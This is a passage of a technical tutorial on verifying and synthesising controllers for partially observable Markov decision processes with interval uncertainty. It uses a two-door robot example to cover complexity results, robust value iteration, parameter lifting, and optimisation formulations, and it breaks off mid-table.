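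The success probability tends to one as k grows, so its supremum is one, but no policy attains it. A policy that never opens a door never succeeds, and any policy that does open a door might open the wrong one, because every finite string of readings can occur whichever door is safe.

### Four meanings of winning

The two-door robot shows why a requirement of "probability one" is ambiguous. Researchers who study games distinguish four questions:

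- Sure winning asks for a policy under which every possible run meets the objective.
- Almost-sure winning asks for a policy that meets the objective with probability one whatever nature does.
- Limit-sure winning asks whether, for every ε > 0, some policy guarantees at least 1 − ε. The policy may depend on ε.
- Quantitative winning asks whether the best guaranteed value, attained or not, is at least a given p.

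The two-door robot wins limit-surely but not almost-surely. The kerb-climbing robot wins almost-surely if each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.1. It does not win surely, because every attempt could fail, although this has probability zero.

In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (August 2026), Latha, Reji and colleagues worked out the complexity of all four questions for rectangular polytopic sets and dynamic uncertainty. ω-regular objectives cover safety, reachability and the usual temporal-logic requirements on infinite runs. As in their work on rewards, they translate these models into partially observable stochastic games and back. Both translations take polynomial time, so known results about the games also apply to the models.

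Translating an uncertain POMDP into a game adds one state for every state-action pair. When the agent takes action a in state s, the game moves to the new state (s, a), where nature chooses a corner of the polytope of allowed distributions. Chance then draws the next state from that distribution. For example, when the robot looks while the left door is safe, the corners are accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9, and nature can get any accuracy in between by randomising.

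In the other direction, nature's moves have to become uncertainty sets, but the timing differs. In the game, nature may receive an observation between the agent's move and its own, while in an uncertain POMDP it responds to the agent's action at once. Latha and colleagues insert a dummy state before each of nature's states. The dummy state has the same observations as nature's state and gives the agent a single action. They then delete nature's state and give the dummy state an uncertainty set whose corners are the distributions that nature's moves would have produced. Nature now has its observation when it chooses, and picking a point in the polytope has the same effect as randomising over its old moves.

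If nature does not see the state either, an additional construction is needed. In these uncertain POMDPs, nature specifies a distribution for every state the system might be in, whereas in the usual games it picks one action without knowing the state. The construction has nature choose for one state at a time and uses only the choice for the true state.

The running times assume that the input lists every corner, but a small number of intervals can produce a very large number of corners. For example, if a state-action pair has 20 possible successors, each with a probability between 0.025 and 0.075, then each corner gives 0.075 to ten successors and 0.025 to the other ten, so there are 184,756 corners. A translation that takes polynomial time in the length of the list may therefore take exponential time in the number of intervals.

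The table gives the results for an agent that cannot see the state. An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. A Büchi objective requires visiting target states infinitely often, and a co-Büchi objective requires visiting bad states only finitely often.

| Objective | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Quantitative |
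|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Co-Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
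| All ω-regular | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If both the agent and nature see the state, every question in the table is decidable. Deciding sure, almost-sure or limit-sure winning takes linear time for safety and reachability, and the quantitative questions lie in both NP and coNP. An agent that cannot see the state may have to track the set of states it could be in, and 20 states have more than a million such sets.

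The open entries matter less for graph-preserving interval models, where almost-sure reachability has the same answer as in any single instantiation, whatever nature sees. In an ordinary POMDP, a controller that randomises and remembers only which states are possible is enough for almost-sure reachability. If such a controller reaches the target almost surely in one instantiation, then from any point of the run there is a path to the target whose length is below a fixed bound. Nature can make that path unlikely, but its probability stays above a fixed positive number, so the controller still reaches the target with probability one. The open question concerns sets in which nature can remove transitions.

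Verifying POMDPs against ω-regular properties is undecidable even without interval uncertainty. *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words* (2009) proves this by reducing a version of the emptiness problem to this verification problem. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out that the undecidability proofs for almost-sure winning depend on policies with infinite memory. The quantitative question, however, stays undecidable when policies are restricted to finite controllers of any size.

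### Limits on time

If the run has at most n steps, there are finitely many histories, so the quantitative question becomes decidable. Under dynamic uncertainty, the model is a finite game. Under static uncertainty, the question is whether some choice of action probabilities keeps a polynomial in the action and model probabilities at or above λ for all admissible model probabilities. Tarski's procedure decides all such statements about real numbers, but it is far too slow for models of practical size.

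Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that, even without uncertainty, the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps n is at most polynomial in the size of the model. The two-door robot has three actions and two possible readings, so it has up to 3^(2ⁿ − 1) deterministic policies, which is about 14 million for four steps and about 6 · 10¹⁴ for five.

An answer for a limited number of steps may also not hold for longer runs. With four steps, enough for three looks and opening a door, the best guarantee is 0.784, so no controller meets a threshold of 0.8. With six steps, following the majority of five looks guarantees 0.837. A positive result for reachability still holds for longer runs because the robot has already reached the target, but a positive result for safety may not, because a robot that avoids bad states for six steps may enter one at the seventh.

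If the discount factor is γ and every reward lies between 0 and R, the rewards after the first H steps add at most γᴴR/(1 − γ) to the value. An algorithm can therefore approximate the best value by solving the problem for only H steps. With γ = 0.95 and R = 1, 149 steps are enough to get within 0.01. In principle this works for any positive tolerance, which contradicts the claim in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that even near-optimal discounted planning is undecidable. Madani and colleagues proved that deciding whether the value exceeds a threshold is still undecidable, since the value may lie closer to the threshold than any tolerance the algorithm tries.

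Discounting can also change which controller is best. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for opening the safe door, multiplied by 0.95 for each look before it. With the worst sensor, waiting for a lead of two is worth 0.712 and waiting for a lead of three only 0.682. The discounted optimum is therefore to wait for a lead of two, which succeeds with probability 0.845, although the engineer asked for 0.9. A discount factor closer to one reduces this effect. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that discounted rewards can approximate safety probabilities as closely as desired, but the factor needed depends on the model.

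### Limits on memory

Most synthesis methods restrict the controller to a fixed number of memory nodes. The controller is then described by finitely many probabilities, those of each action and of each next node. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, show that finding these probabilities is equivalent to finding parameter values for a parametric Markov chain, in which the transition probabilities are polynomials. For instance, suppose the controller takes an action with probability p, the POMDP then moves to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the controller stays in its node with probability q. The chain then has a transition with probability 0.6pq. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of nodes.

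The two doors with accuracy 0.7 and a memoryless controller give a small example. After a reading of "left", the controller opens the left door with probability p, and after "right" it opens the right door with probability r. Otherwise it looks again. If x and y are its success probabilities when the left and the right door are safe, then

x = 0.7p + (0.7(1 − p) + 0.3(1 − r))x
y = 0.7r + (0.7(1 − r) + 0.3(1 − p))y,

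with x = y = 0 if p = r = 0. The controller passes if ½x + ½y ≥ 0.75. Products such as px make the problem nonlinear, and both equations use the same p and r because the robot cannot tell the two situations apart.

The existential theory of the reals consists of the true statements of the form "there are real numbers that satisfy these polynomial equations and inequalities". Algorithms can decide any such statement using polynomial memory, though they may take exponential time. For the robot, no suitable p and r exist, which agrees with the earlier bound of 0.7 for memoryless controllers. When the probabilities are given as intervals, the inequality must hold for every admissible probability, so the statement also contains a "for all". It is still decidable, but the optimisation methods for this case use approximations instead of solving it exactly.

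Fixing the policy's memory makes the problem decidable but still hard. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the best randomised controller of a given kind is NP-hard. Junges and colleagues add that the memoryless case is also at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, which is not known to be in NP. Limit-sure reachability is undecidable with unlimited memory but NP-complete for small-memory policies (*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, 2024).

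Accepting a slightly worse controller may not make the task easy either. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) proved that for some variants of the planning problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy whose value is within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best. For other variants, they proved that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist.

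Randomisation can partly replace memory. Vlassis and colleagues note that a randomised controller can outperform every deterministic one of the same size in some POMDPs. In the two-door example, the three-node controller that waits for a lead of two can be changed to open the door only one time in ten when the lead reaches two, and otherwise stay in its node as if the lead were still one. This raises its worst-case success from 0.845 to 0.915, enough for the threshold of 0.9. The randomised controller needs about 23 looks on average under the worst sensor, compared with 6.4 for the five-node controller that waits for a lead of three.

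If a search finds no suitable controller with k nodes, a larger one may still exist. For example, an exhaustive search can correctly find no memoryless controller that meets a threshold of 0.9 even though a three-node controller does.

No algorithm can compute, from the model and a strict reachability threshold, a number of controller nodes that is always enough when some policy meets the threshold. If one could, testing every size up to that number would decide the emptiness problem, which is undecidable.

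### Learning a controller from a planner

Since no method can always succeed, Chakraborty and colleagues combine a fast planner that gives no guarantees with a check that does. Their method, CPLUS, looks for a finite-state controller that avoids bad states with probability above α in an ordinary POMDP. It adapts L*, an algorithm for learning finite automata from queries.

CPLUS queries a sampling-based planner for the action to take after various histories, and builds a small controller that matches these actions and generalises from them. A model checker then computes the controller's exact safety probability in the product Markov chain, in polynomial time. CPLUS stops if the controller passes. Otherwise, the model checker returns a finite set of paths to bad states with a total probability of at least 1 − α. CPLUS searches these paths for an action that differs from the planner's choice,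 and uses the difference to refine the controller.

In one example, a robot on a grid must stay inside it and avoid bad cells with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The first controller always moves right, so the robot leaves the grid after four successful moves. The first four moves all succeed with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so this controller fails the check. After one refinement, CPLUS finds a four-node controller that moves right three times and then alternates between two safe cells. It succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which is above the threshold.

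Any controller that CPLUS returns is correct, whatever the quality of the planner. CPLUS is guaranteed to terminate with a controller if the planner's policy is regular (representable by a finite-state controller) and beats the threshold by some margin. If the policy is not good enough, CPLUS may report failure even though a suitable controller exists. In experiments, a prototype solved some safety problems that were difficult for existing formal tools, but Chakraborty and colleagues recommend it as one method among several.

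CPLUS assumes exact probabilities. With intervals, the model checker would have to test each proposed controller against every instantiation and take the failing paths from an instantiation in which the controller fails.

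## Verifying a fixed controller against every admissible model

Once the controller is fixed, only the model's probabilities remain undetermined, and a single calculation finds their worst case. Testing each model separately is impossible because there are uncountably many. The calculation is fast if the probabilities may change during the run. If they are unknown but constant, its result is still safe but sometimes pessimistic, and an exact answer takes more work.

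### What remains when the controller is fixed

The controller that looks until one side leads by two has three memory nodes: a tie, a lead of one for "left" and a lead of one for "right". If the left door is safe, the product has three states in which the robot looks and two in which it has opened a door.

- At a tie, a correct reading gives a lead of one for the safe door, and a wrong reading gives a lead of one for the unsafe door.
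- When the safe door leads by one, a correct reading makes the robot open it, and a wrong reading brings back the tie.
- When the unsafe door leads by one, a correct reading brings back the tie, and a wrong reading makes the robot open the unsafe door.

Every correct reading has a probability in [0.7, 0.9] and every wrong one a probability in [0.1, 0.3]. The result is an interval Markov chain, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are given as intervals. The chain for a safe right door looks the same.

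In these chains the hidden state never moves. In general, it moves first and the reading arrives afterwards, so the probability of going from state s and node n to state s′ and node n′ is a product:

P(s, a, s′) · (total probability in s′ of the readings that take the controller from n to n′).

Multiplying the bounds to give each product transition one interval gives nature too much freedom. Suppose a robot enters corridor A or corridor B with probability exactly 0.5 each, then reads a sign correctly with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. For each corridor, the product intervals are [0.35, 0.45] for a correct reading and [0.05, 0.15] for a wrong one. Nature can pick 0.45 and 0.15 for A, and 0.35 and 0.05 for B. These add up to one, but the robot then enters A with probability 0.6, which the model does not allow.

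*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, by Kraske, Ho and colleagues, avoids this by splitting each step of the interval Markov chain in two. In the first half-step, the hidden state moves with its usual probabilities while the memory node stays the same. In the second, the observation arrives and the memory node changes, with probabilities that lie within the intervals and sum to one for that half-step alone. Rewards count only in the first half-step, and each half-step is discounted by √γ, so a full step is discounted by γ.

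The definition allows the combined probability of all readings that trigger the same memory update to shift by at most δ, which can be too little. If a sensor has four readings and each of two updates is triggered by two of them, shifting each reading's probability by δ can change the combined probability by 2δ, so the interval for that update would have to be wider. Sensors with only two possible readings do not have this problem.

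### Robust value iteration

Value iteration computes the value of every state of a Markov chain by repeated averaging. The new value of a state is its reward plus the average of its successors' old values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Robust value iteration does the same with the worst weights the intervals allow:

Vₖ₊₁(q) = R(q) + min Σ p(q′) · Vₖ(q′),

where the minimum is over all distributions p that respect the intervals of state q. For a reachability specification there are no rewards. Target states have the value one throughout, and all other states start at zero.

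A greedy rule finds the minimum without a general optimisation method:

1. Give every successor its lower bound.
2. Hand out the remaining probability to the successor with the lowest value until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next lowest, until nothing is left.

Suppose the successors have values 10, 4 and 0, with probability intervals [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.3]. The lower bounds sum to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to assign. For the worst case, the successor with value 0 gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound, and the successor with value 4 gets the last 0.1. The worst distribution is therefore (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with value 5 + 0.8 + 0 = 5.8. Assigning the remaining 0.3 to the highest-valued successors first gives the best distribution, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with value 8.4.

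The rule works because moving probability from one successor to another with a lower value always lowers the average, and the greedy distribution leaves no such move possible. Most of the work for each state is sorting its successors. The same minimum is also the solution of a small linear programme, whose dual is useful when the controller is not yet known. Givan, Leach and Dean's 2000 algorithm for bounded-parameter MDPs already used this rule, and Kraske and colleagues apply it to their two-step chain.

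For the two doors, the greedy rule depends only on whether a correct or a wrong reading leads to the worse successor. A correct reading never does, so the rule always selects accuracy 0.7. The values then develop as follows.

| Round | Safe door leads by one | Tie | Unsafe door leads by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.696 | 0.343 |
| 6 | 0.909 | 0.782 | 0.487 |
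| Limit | 0.953 | 0.845 | 0.591 |

The run starts at a tie, so the middle column gives the relevant values. These values rise from zero and never exceed the true worst case, so the engineer can stop after round six, when the guarantee is 0.782 and already exceeds the required 0.75.

Solving for the limit directly gives the same formula as comparing strings of readings did. Write p for the accuracy and V₊, V₀ and V₋ for the three values. Then

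V₊ = p + (1 − p)V₀
V₀ = pV₊ + (1 − p)V₋
V₋ = pV₀.

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives V₀ = p² + 2p(1 − p)V₀, and therefore

V₀ = p² / (1 − 2p(1 − p)) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Value iteration that approaches a probability from below can safely be stopped early when checking that the probability is at least some λ, but when checking that it stays below a limit, stopping early can make an unacceptable probability look acceptable. Suilen and colleagues list several variants of value iteration that address accuracy and convergence problems, including interval iteration and sound value iteration. They also note that model checkers such as PRISM and Storm implement dynamic programming for robust MDPs.

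In *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018), Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues worked directly with beliefs. Each pair of action and observation updates the belief by its own formula, so they treated the belief as a switched system, one that jumps between several update rules. A barrier certificate is a function of the belief that is at most zero at the start, is positive for every belief that violates the requirement, and never increases in any update the intervals allow. If such a function exists, no run can reach a forbidden belief from the start. They searched for polynomial certificates with sum-of-squares programming, which replaces the condition that a polynomial is never negative with the easier-to-check condition that it is a sum of squares. A failed search is inconclusive, because a polynomial of higher degree might still work.

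### When the probabilities stay the same

The product chain has a separate interval for every pair of a hidden state and a memory node. The sensor has a single accuracy, q_L, when the left door is safe, but the chain has three intervals for it, one for each memory node. Nature can therefore make the sensor less accurate at a tie than at a lead of one.

A dynamic nature has exactly this freedom. Kraske and colleagues prove that it gains nothing from remembering the whole history rather than just the current memory node. The controller's future behaviour depends on the past only through its node, so nature faces the same problem after any two histories that end in the same state and node. Robust value iteration on the two-step chain therefore converges to the exact worst case under dynamic uncertainty.

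Under static uncertainty the result is a lower bound and can be pessimistic, as it is for the matching bet on a coin of constant bias. The bound is exact for the lead-by-two controller, because the greedy rule picks an accuracy of 0.7 at every node and a fixed sensor can have that accuracy.

Kraske and colleagues give an example where the two cases differ. A rover has to decide whether to drive through a corridor of sand or take a longer route. The sand is passable if its grains are either large and smooth or small and angular. The rover measures the size first, then the texture, and drives through if the readings indicate that the sand is passable.

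Suppose the sand is impassable because its grains are large and angular. If the rover has correctly read the size as "large", an incorrect texture reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand. If it has misread the size as "small", the correct texture reading of "angular" sends it into the sand. The worst case for the rover would therefore be a texture sensor that is wrong in the node reached after "large" and right in the node reached after "small".

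With a permitted deviation of 0.1, a fixed nature must use the same error rate in both nodes, and it chooses 0.11. A dynamic nature uses 0.11 after "large" and 0.01 after "small". The worst-case value is 0.8521 against the fixed nature and 0.8466 against the dynamic one. The difference is small because the rover reaches the second node only after misreading the size, which happens with probability at most 0.11.

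### Parameter lifting

For a fixed sensor, the exact method again uses a parametric Markov chain, whose parameters are now the sensor's accuracies instead of the controller's choices. The same accuracy q can appear in many transitions. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys the questions one can ask about such a chain. The relevant question here is whether the chain satisfies the specification for every parameter value in a given region. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers it in general.

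Parameter lifting checks a fixed controller against every admissible model by repeated approximation. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced the method for chains whose transition expressions are linear in each parameter separately. The method first gives every state its own copy of each parameter, which removes the links between states. The lowest and highest values then occur when each copy is at one end of its range, so the chain becomes an ordinary MDP in which nature, the only player, chooses an end for each copy. Minimising over nature's choices gives a lower bound on the value in the region, and maximising gives an upper bound.

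The whole region passes if the lower bound meets the threshold and fails if the upper bound falls below it. Otherwise, the method splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. The copies can differ less within a smaller piece, so the bounds move closer together.

For example, the majority controller opens a door after two looks if the readings agree. Suppose the engineer wants this to happen in at least 56% of runs, because a third look is slow. With a fixed accuracy q, the readings agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which has a minimum of 0.58 at q = 0.7. The requirement therefore holds, but this cannot be concluded directly from the lifted model, which allows accuracy 0.7 after a correct first reading and 0.9 after a wrong one. The probability of agreement is then only 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.52.

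| Range of accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result for 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.520 | 0.840 | undecided |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.660 | 0.830 | passes |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.700 | undecided |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 0.613 | 0.690 | passes |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.565 | 0.638 | passes |

Two cuts are enough to prove that the requirement holds for every fixed sensor accuracy. If the accuracy can change between observations, the true worst case is 0.52 and the requirement fails.

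If the engineer had asked for 65%, the answer would change from fail to pass at an accuracy of about 0.774. The piece containing this value stays undecided no matter how many cuts are made. Tools therefore aim to classify most of the parameter space. The 2016 paper reports quickly classifying at least 95% of it on models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions. It also extends the method to parametric MDPs, in which the agent still has choices, so lifting produces a game between the agent and nature.

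Much of the speed comes from reusing work. In the Storm implementation described in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), the lifted model has the same graph for every region, so Storm builds it once as a template and replaces only the numbers. Many transitions share an expression, which Storm evaluates once per region. It also shrinks the chain first by merging equivalent states and eliminating transitions without parameters. It calculates in floating point, then repeats the decisive calculation in exact fractions before accepting or rejecting a region, so a rounding error cannot produce a false proof.

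Region splitting scales poorly with the number of parameters. Halving a region along each of ten parameters yields 1,024 pieces, and a POMDP may well have a separate accuracy parameter for every hidden state.

### How far a sensor may drift

All of this assumes that the engineer can supply the intervals. Often the engineer has only a nominal model and a controller designed for it, and doesn't know how wrong the model may be. Kraske and colleagues instead compute the largest error in the observation probabilities that the controller can tolerate.

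Each observation probability may differ from its nominal value by at most δ. Observations that are impossible in the nominal model stay impossible, and a small lower bound can keep the probabilities of the others above zero. The goal is to find the largest δ for which the controller's value never drops by more than a chosen amount. Increasing δ only adds models, so it can never raise the worst-case value. The largest δ can therefore be found by bisection, which starts with the range from zero to one, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the answer.

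For the lead-by-two controller with nominal accuracy 0.8 and threshold 0.75, the search runs like this:

- δ = 0.5 allows accuracy 0.3, and the controller fails.
- δ = 0.25 allows 0.55, where the worst case is 0.599, and it fails.
- δ = 0.125 allows 0.675, where the worst case is 0.812, and it passes.
- δ = 0.1875 allows 0.6125, where the worst case is 0.714, and it fails.

The answer lies between the last two values, and 24 halvings bring the error below 10⁻⁷. The algorithm returns the lower end of the final range, a value that has passed the test. Here the formula gives the answer directly, since p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) ≥ 0.75 means that p/(1 − p) is at least √3, so p is at least about 0.634.

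| Controller | Lowest accuracy that meets 0.75 | Tolerated drop from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| Majority of three looks | 0.674 | 0.126 |
| Lead of two | 0.634 | 0.166 |
| Lead of three | 0.591 | 0.209 |

This is a useful way to compare controllers when the interval [0.7, 0.9] is a guess. For example, an engineer who suspects that the sensor's accuracy may fall to 0.65 in bad light can see that majority voting would no longer be enough.

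The test at each midpoint depends on the kind of uncertainty, which Kraske and colleagues describe using Bovy and colleagues' notion of stickiness. With a dynamic nature, the test evaluates the two-step interval chain, which they show can be done by solving a linear programme. The whole search then takes polynomial time for discounted rewards, or for undiscounted runs with a limited number of steps. With a static nature, the test uses parameter lifting, and the time can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The dynamic δ takes less computation and can serve as a cautious substitute for the static one.

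They tested both versions on standard problems, using near-optimal policies from the POMDP solver SARSOP. In Tiger, a textbook problem similar to the two-door example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen before opening either. In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks with an imperfect sensor. In the Baby problem, a carer decides when to feed a baby based on noisy signs of hunger.

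The policies differ greatly in how much error they tolerate. If a 5% loss of value is permitted, the observation probabilities may be off by only 0.0031 for the Tiger policy, compared with 0.0268 for Baby and 0.1413 for one RockSample model. In Tiger, the usual penalty for opening the wrong door is ten times the reward for opening the right one, so mistakes greatly reduce the policy's value. In that RockSample model, even a completely wrong sensor reduces the policy's value by at most about 35%, so every δ is acceptable if the permitted loss is larger than that.

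As a check, Kraske and colleagues drew at least 100,000 random models for each of these results from the extreme points of the permitted set, and none did worse than the computed worst case. Random models with a fixed sensor reached the same loss, so the dynamic bound was no more pessimistic than necessary in these tests. They found the fixed and dynamic worst cases very close in many problems and leave open why.

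The running times are another matter.

| Problem | States in the two-step chain | Time, dynamic | Parameters left after simplification | Time, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 33,643 | 1.7 s | 2 | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid | 376,381 | 351 s | 2 | 12,487 s |
| RockSample, 8 × 8 grid | 1,540,191 | 1,844 s | not reported | not reported |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 385 | 0.006 s | 8 | 277 s |
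| Tiger, 6 steps | 729 | 0.013 s | 10 | out of memory |

These results come from single runs on a desktop computer. The static times include only the work inside Storm, and the static RockSample runs stop after 35 steps while the dynamic ones have no limit, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Even so, in the Tiger rows, ten parameters were enough to exhaust the 23 GB of memory available to Storm on a chain with only 729 states.

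One case study compares two policies for inspecting parts in a factory. One relies on a machine that is 99% accurate. The other uses a machine that is about 90% accurate and compensates through the way it combines measurements. Under its own nominal model, each policy lets through roughly one in a hundred faulty parts, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error, which a comparison of nominal error rates would not show.

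The method uses a single δ for all readings, so it does not identify which sensor setting deserves recalibration. It also does not account for errors in the transition probabilities. The proofs assume that the worst case is evaluated exactly, but the programs stop at a precision of 10⁻⁷.

### Measuring a policy against the best possible one

A verified guarantee of 0.784 is enough for an engineer who needs a controller to meet a threshold of 0.75. Researchers who compare planning methods also need to know whether a better controller exists and whether their test problems are hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones, and the guarantee does not establish either. Krale and colleagues address both questions.

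Krale and colleagues observe that some robust POMDPs are easier than they look, because a planner can find an optimal policy while considering only a subset of nature's policies. The two-door problem with at most three looks is an example. A planner that ignores the interval and assumes accuracy 0.7 throughout arrives at majority voting, which is also the best policy against every other nature. A method could therefore succeed on this problem without seriously handling uncertainty. Krale and colleagues call a problem solvable for a set of nature policies if considering that set is enough to find an optimal agent policy. They construct three benchmarks that are solvable only for expressive sets of nature policies. In their experiments, planning against naive nature policies did not solve these benchmarks.

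Scoring a policy on such problems requires nature's best reply to it, because a weaker reply makes the policy look better than it is. Krale and colleagues compute the best reply by solving an equivalent MDP, which exists because fixing the agent's policy leaves nature as the only decision-maker. If the policy is a finite-state controller and nature sees everything, each MDP state can be a pair of hidden state and memory node, and nature's actions are the corners of the interval sets. In each of the three look states of the lead-by-two controller, nature then chooses between accuracy 0.7 and accuracy 0.9. The evaluation was accurate in Krale and colleagues' experiments.

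The value of a policy is a lower bound on what the best policy can guarantee. Krale and colleagues extend two well-known upper bounds from ordinary POMDPs to robust ones. The gap between a policy's value and an upper bound limits how much any other policy could improve on it. One simple upper bound is the value the agent would have if it could see the hidden state, since extra information cannot hurt it. For the two doors this bound is one. With at most three looks, majority voting is optimal at 0.784, but the bound alone would allow an improvement of up to 0.216. Upper bounds that give the agent too much information can therefore make good policies look poor. Krale and colleagues nevertheless found in experiments that their two bounds were solid baselines and fast enough to compute to approximate the gap efficiently.

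## Writing controller synthesis as a finite optimisation problem

Robust value iteration can't be applied until the controller is known, because nature's worst choice depends on what the controller does. A synthesis method must therefore find the controller's probabilities at the same time as the values that prove its guarantee. Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, and later Cubuktepe and colleagues, write this search as one optimisation problem. Stated directly, the problem has infinitely many constraints, because the guarantee must hold for every admissible model. The two groups make it finite in different ways.

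### Putting the memory into the model

For synthesis, Junges and colleagues build the product without fixing the controller. In the pair (s, n) of a state and a memory node, the agent observes (z, n), where z is the observation in s. Each action is a pair (a, n′), which means taking action a and continuing in node n′, and it leads to (s′, n′) with probability P(s, a, s′).

The observation in this product includes the current node, so a memoryless policy on it can do exactly what a k-node controller can do on the original model. Suppose that, for a given node and reading, the policy looks and goes to node 1 with probability 0.3, looks and goes to node 2 with probability 0.1, and opens a door with probability 0.6. The corresponding controller looks with probability 0.4 and, if it looks, goes to node 1 with probability 0.75.

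The two-door robot has three actions and three observations (no reading yet, "left" and "right"), so a memoryless policy has 6 free probabilities. A three-node controller has nine pairs of observation and node, and each needs a distribution over nine pairs of action and next node, which gives 9 · 8 = 72 free probabilities. A five-node controller has 210. An engineer who fixes the memory updates in advance, for example by letting the node record which side leads, only has to find the action probabilities, which have 18 free values with three nodes.

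The construction works because the next node may depend on the action. Some papers use controllers whose next node depends only on the current node and the observation. For these controllers, the product allows too many policies, such as one that takes action a and goes to node 1 half the time, and takes b and goes to node 2 the other half. Other papers let the next node depend on the observation that arrives after the action. Junges and colleagues handle this case by inserting an extra state after every action, where the memory can update.

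### Moving the readings into the state

The optimisation problem has to make the agent act the same way in states that give the same observation, which is easiest if the state includes the latest observation. For models with known probabilities, *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) uses pairs (s, z) of a state and an observation, and action a leads from (s, z) to (s′, z′) with probability P(s, a, s′) · O(s′, z′).

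If both factors are intervals, this probability is a product of two uncertain numbers. As in the two-corridor example, multiplying the bounds would let nature make choices that the original model forbids, and splitting the step in two avoids this. Action a first leads from (s, z) to a waiting state s′, where the agent has only one action, and the reading z′ then leads to (s′, z′). Bovy and colleagues confirm that any robust POMDP with uncertain observations has an equivalent robust POMDP with deterministic observations.

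The waiting state also limits the number of copies of each interval. Without it, the robot's accuracy q_L would appear three times, once for each possible previous reading, instead of only in the waiting state for a safe left door. The memory product then copies that state for every node, so nature can still choose a different accuracy in each node.

### The problem with infinitely many constraints

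The unknowns are a probability σ(s, a) for every state and action, and a value V(s) for every state. For a reachability specification, the problem is to maximise V at the starting state subject to these constraints:

- V at the starting state is at least the required threshold.
- V(s) = 1 in target states, and V(s) = 0 in states from which the target is out of reach.
- All σ(s, a) are positive, and in each state they sum to one.
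- σ(s, a) = σ(t, a) whenever s and t have the same observation.
- In every other state, V(s) ≤ Σₐ σ(s, a) · Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) for every admissible P.

The last constraint is an inequality, so V can be lower than the true worst-case probability but not higher. A solution therefore proves that the policy meets the threshold. As with robust value iteration, the proof holds for a dynamic nature, and the bound is conservative for a static one.

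Take again the memoryless controller for the two doors that either opens the indicated door, with probability p_L after "left" and p_R after "right", or looks again. Suppose the left door is safe, and let x be the value in the waiting state, c the value after a correct reading and w the value after a wrong one. Then

x ≤ q·c + (1 − q)·w for every q in [0.7, 0.9]
c ≤ p_L + (1 − p_L)·x
w ≤ (1 − p_R)·x.

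The right door gives three more constraints with the same p_L and p_R.

The constraint on x stands for infinitely many constraints, one for each q. An optimisation problem with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints is called "semi-infinite".

The other two constraints are bilinear because they multiply a policy probability by a value. This makes the problem nonconvex, so the point halfway between two solutions may not be a solution. For example, c = 1 is allowed at p_L = 1, x = 0 and at p_L = 0, x = 1. Halfway between them, at p_L = x = 0.5, the right-hand side is only 0.75, so c = 1 is not allowed.

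Specifications on expected reward need only small changes. The value is zero in goal states, and every step adds its reward. Cubuktepe and colleagues require that every policy eventually reaches the goal, so that the total is well defined. For an expected cost that must stay below a limit, the inequality is reversed. Suilen and colleagues allow probability and expected-reward specifications in one problem, with one policy and two sets of values. For example, an engineer could require a success probability of at least 0.75 and at most four looks on average. Nature's worst case may differ between these two requirements.

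### Enumerating the corners

The greedy rule cannot replace the "for every P" in the last constraint, because it depends on which successors have the lowest values, and these values are still unknown. However, for any fixed values, the right-hand side is linear in P. A linear function on a polytope takes its minimum at a corner, so the constraint holds for every P if it holds at every corner.

Suilen and colleagues write the intervals for n successors and the condition that the probabilities sum to one as 2n + 2 linear inequalities, and compute the corners with a standard algorithm, the double description method. In the example with intervals [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.3] and successor values 10, 4 and 0, there are four corners:

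| Corner | Average of 10, 4 and 0 |
|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 8.4 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 6.4 |
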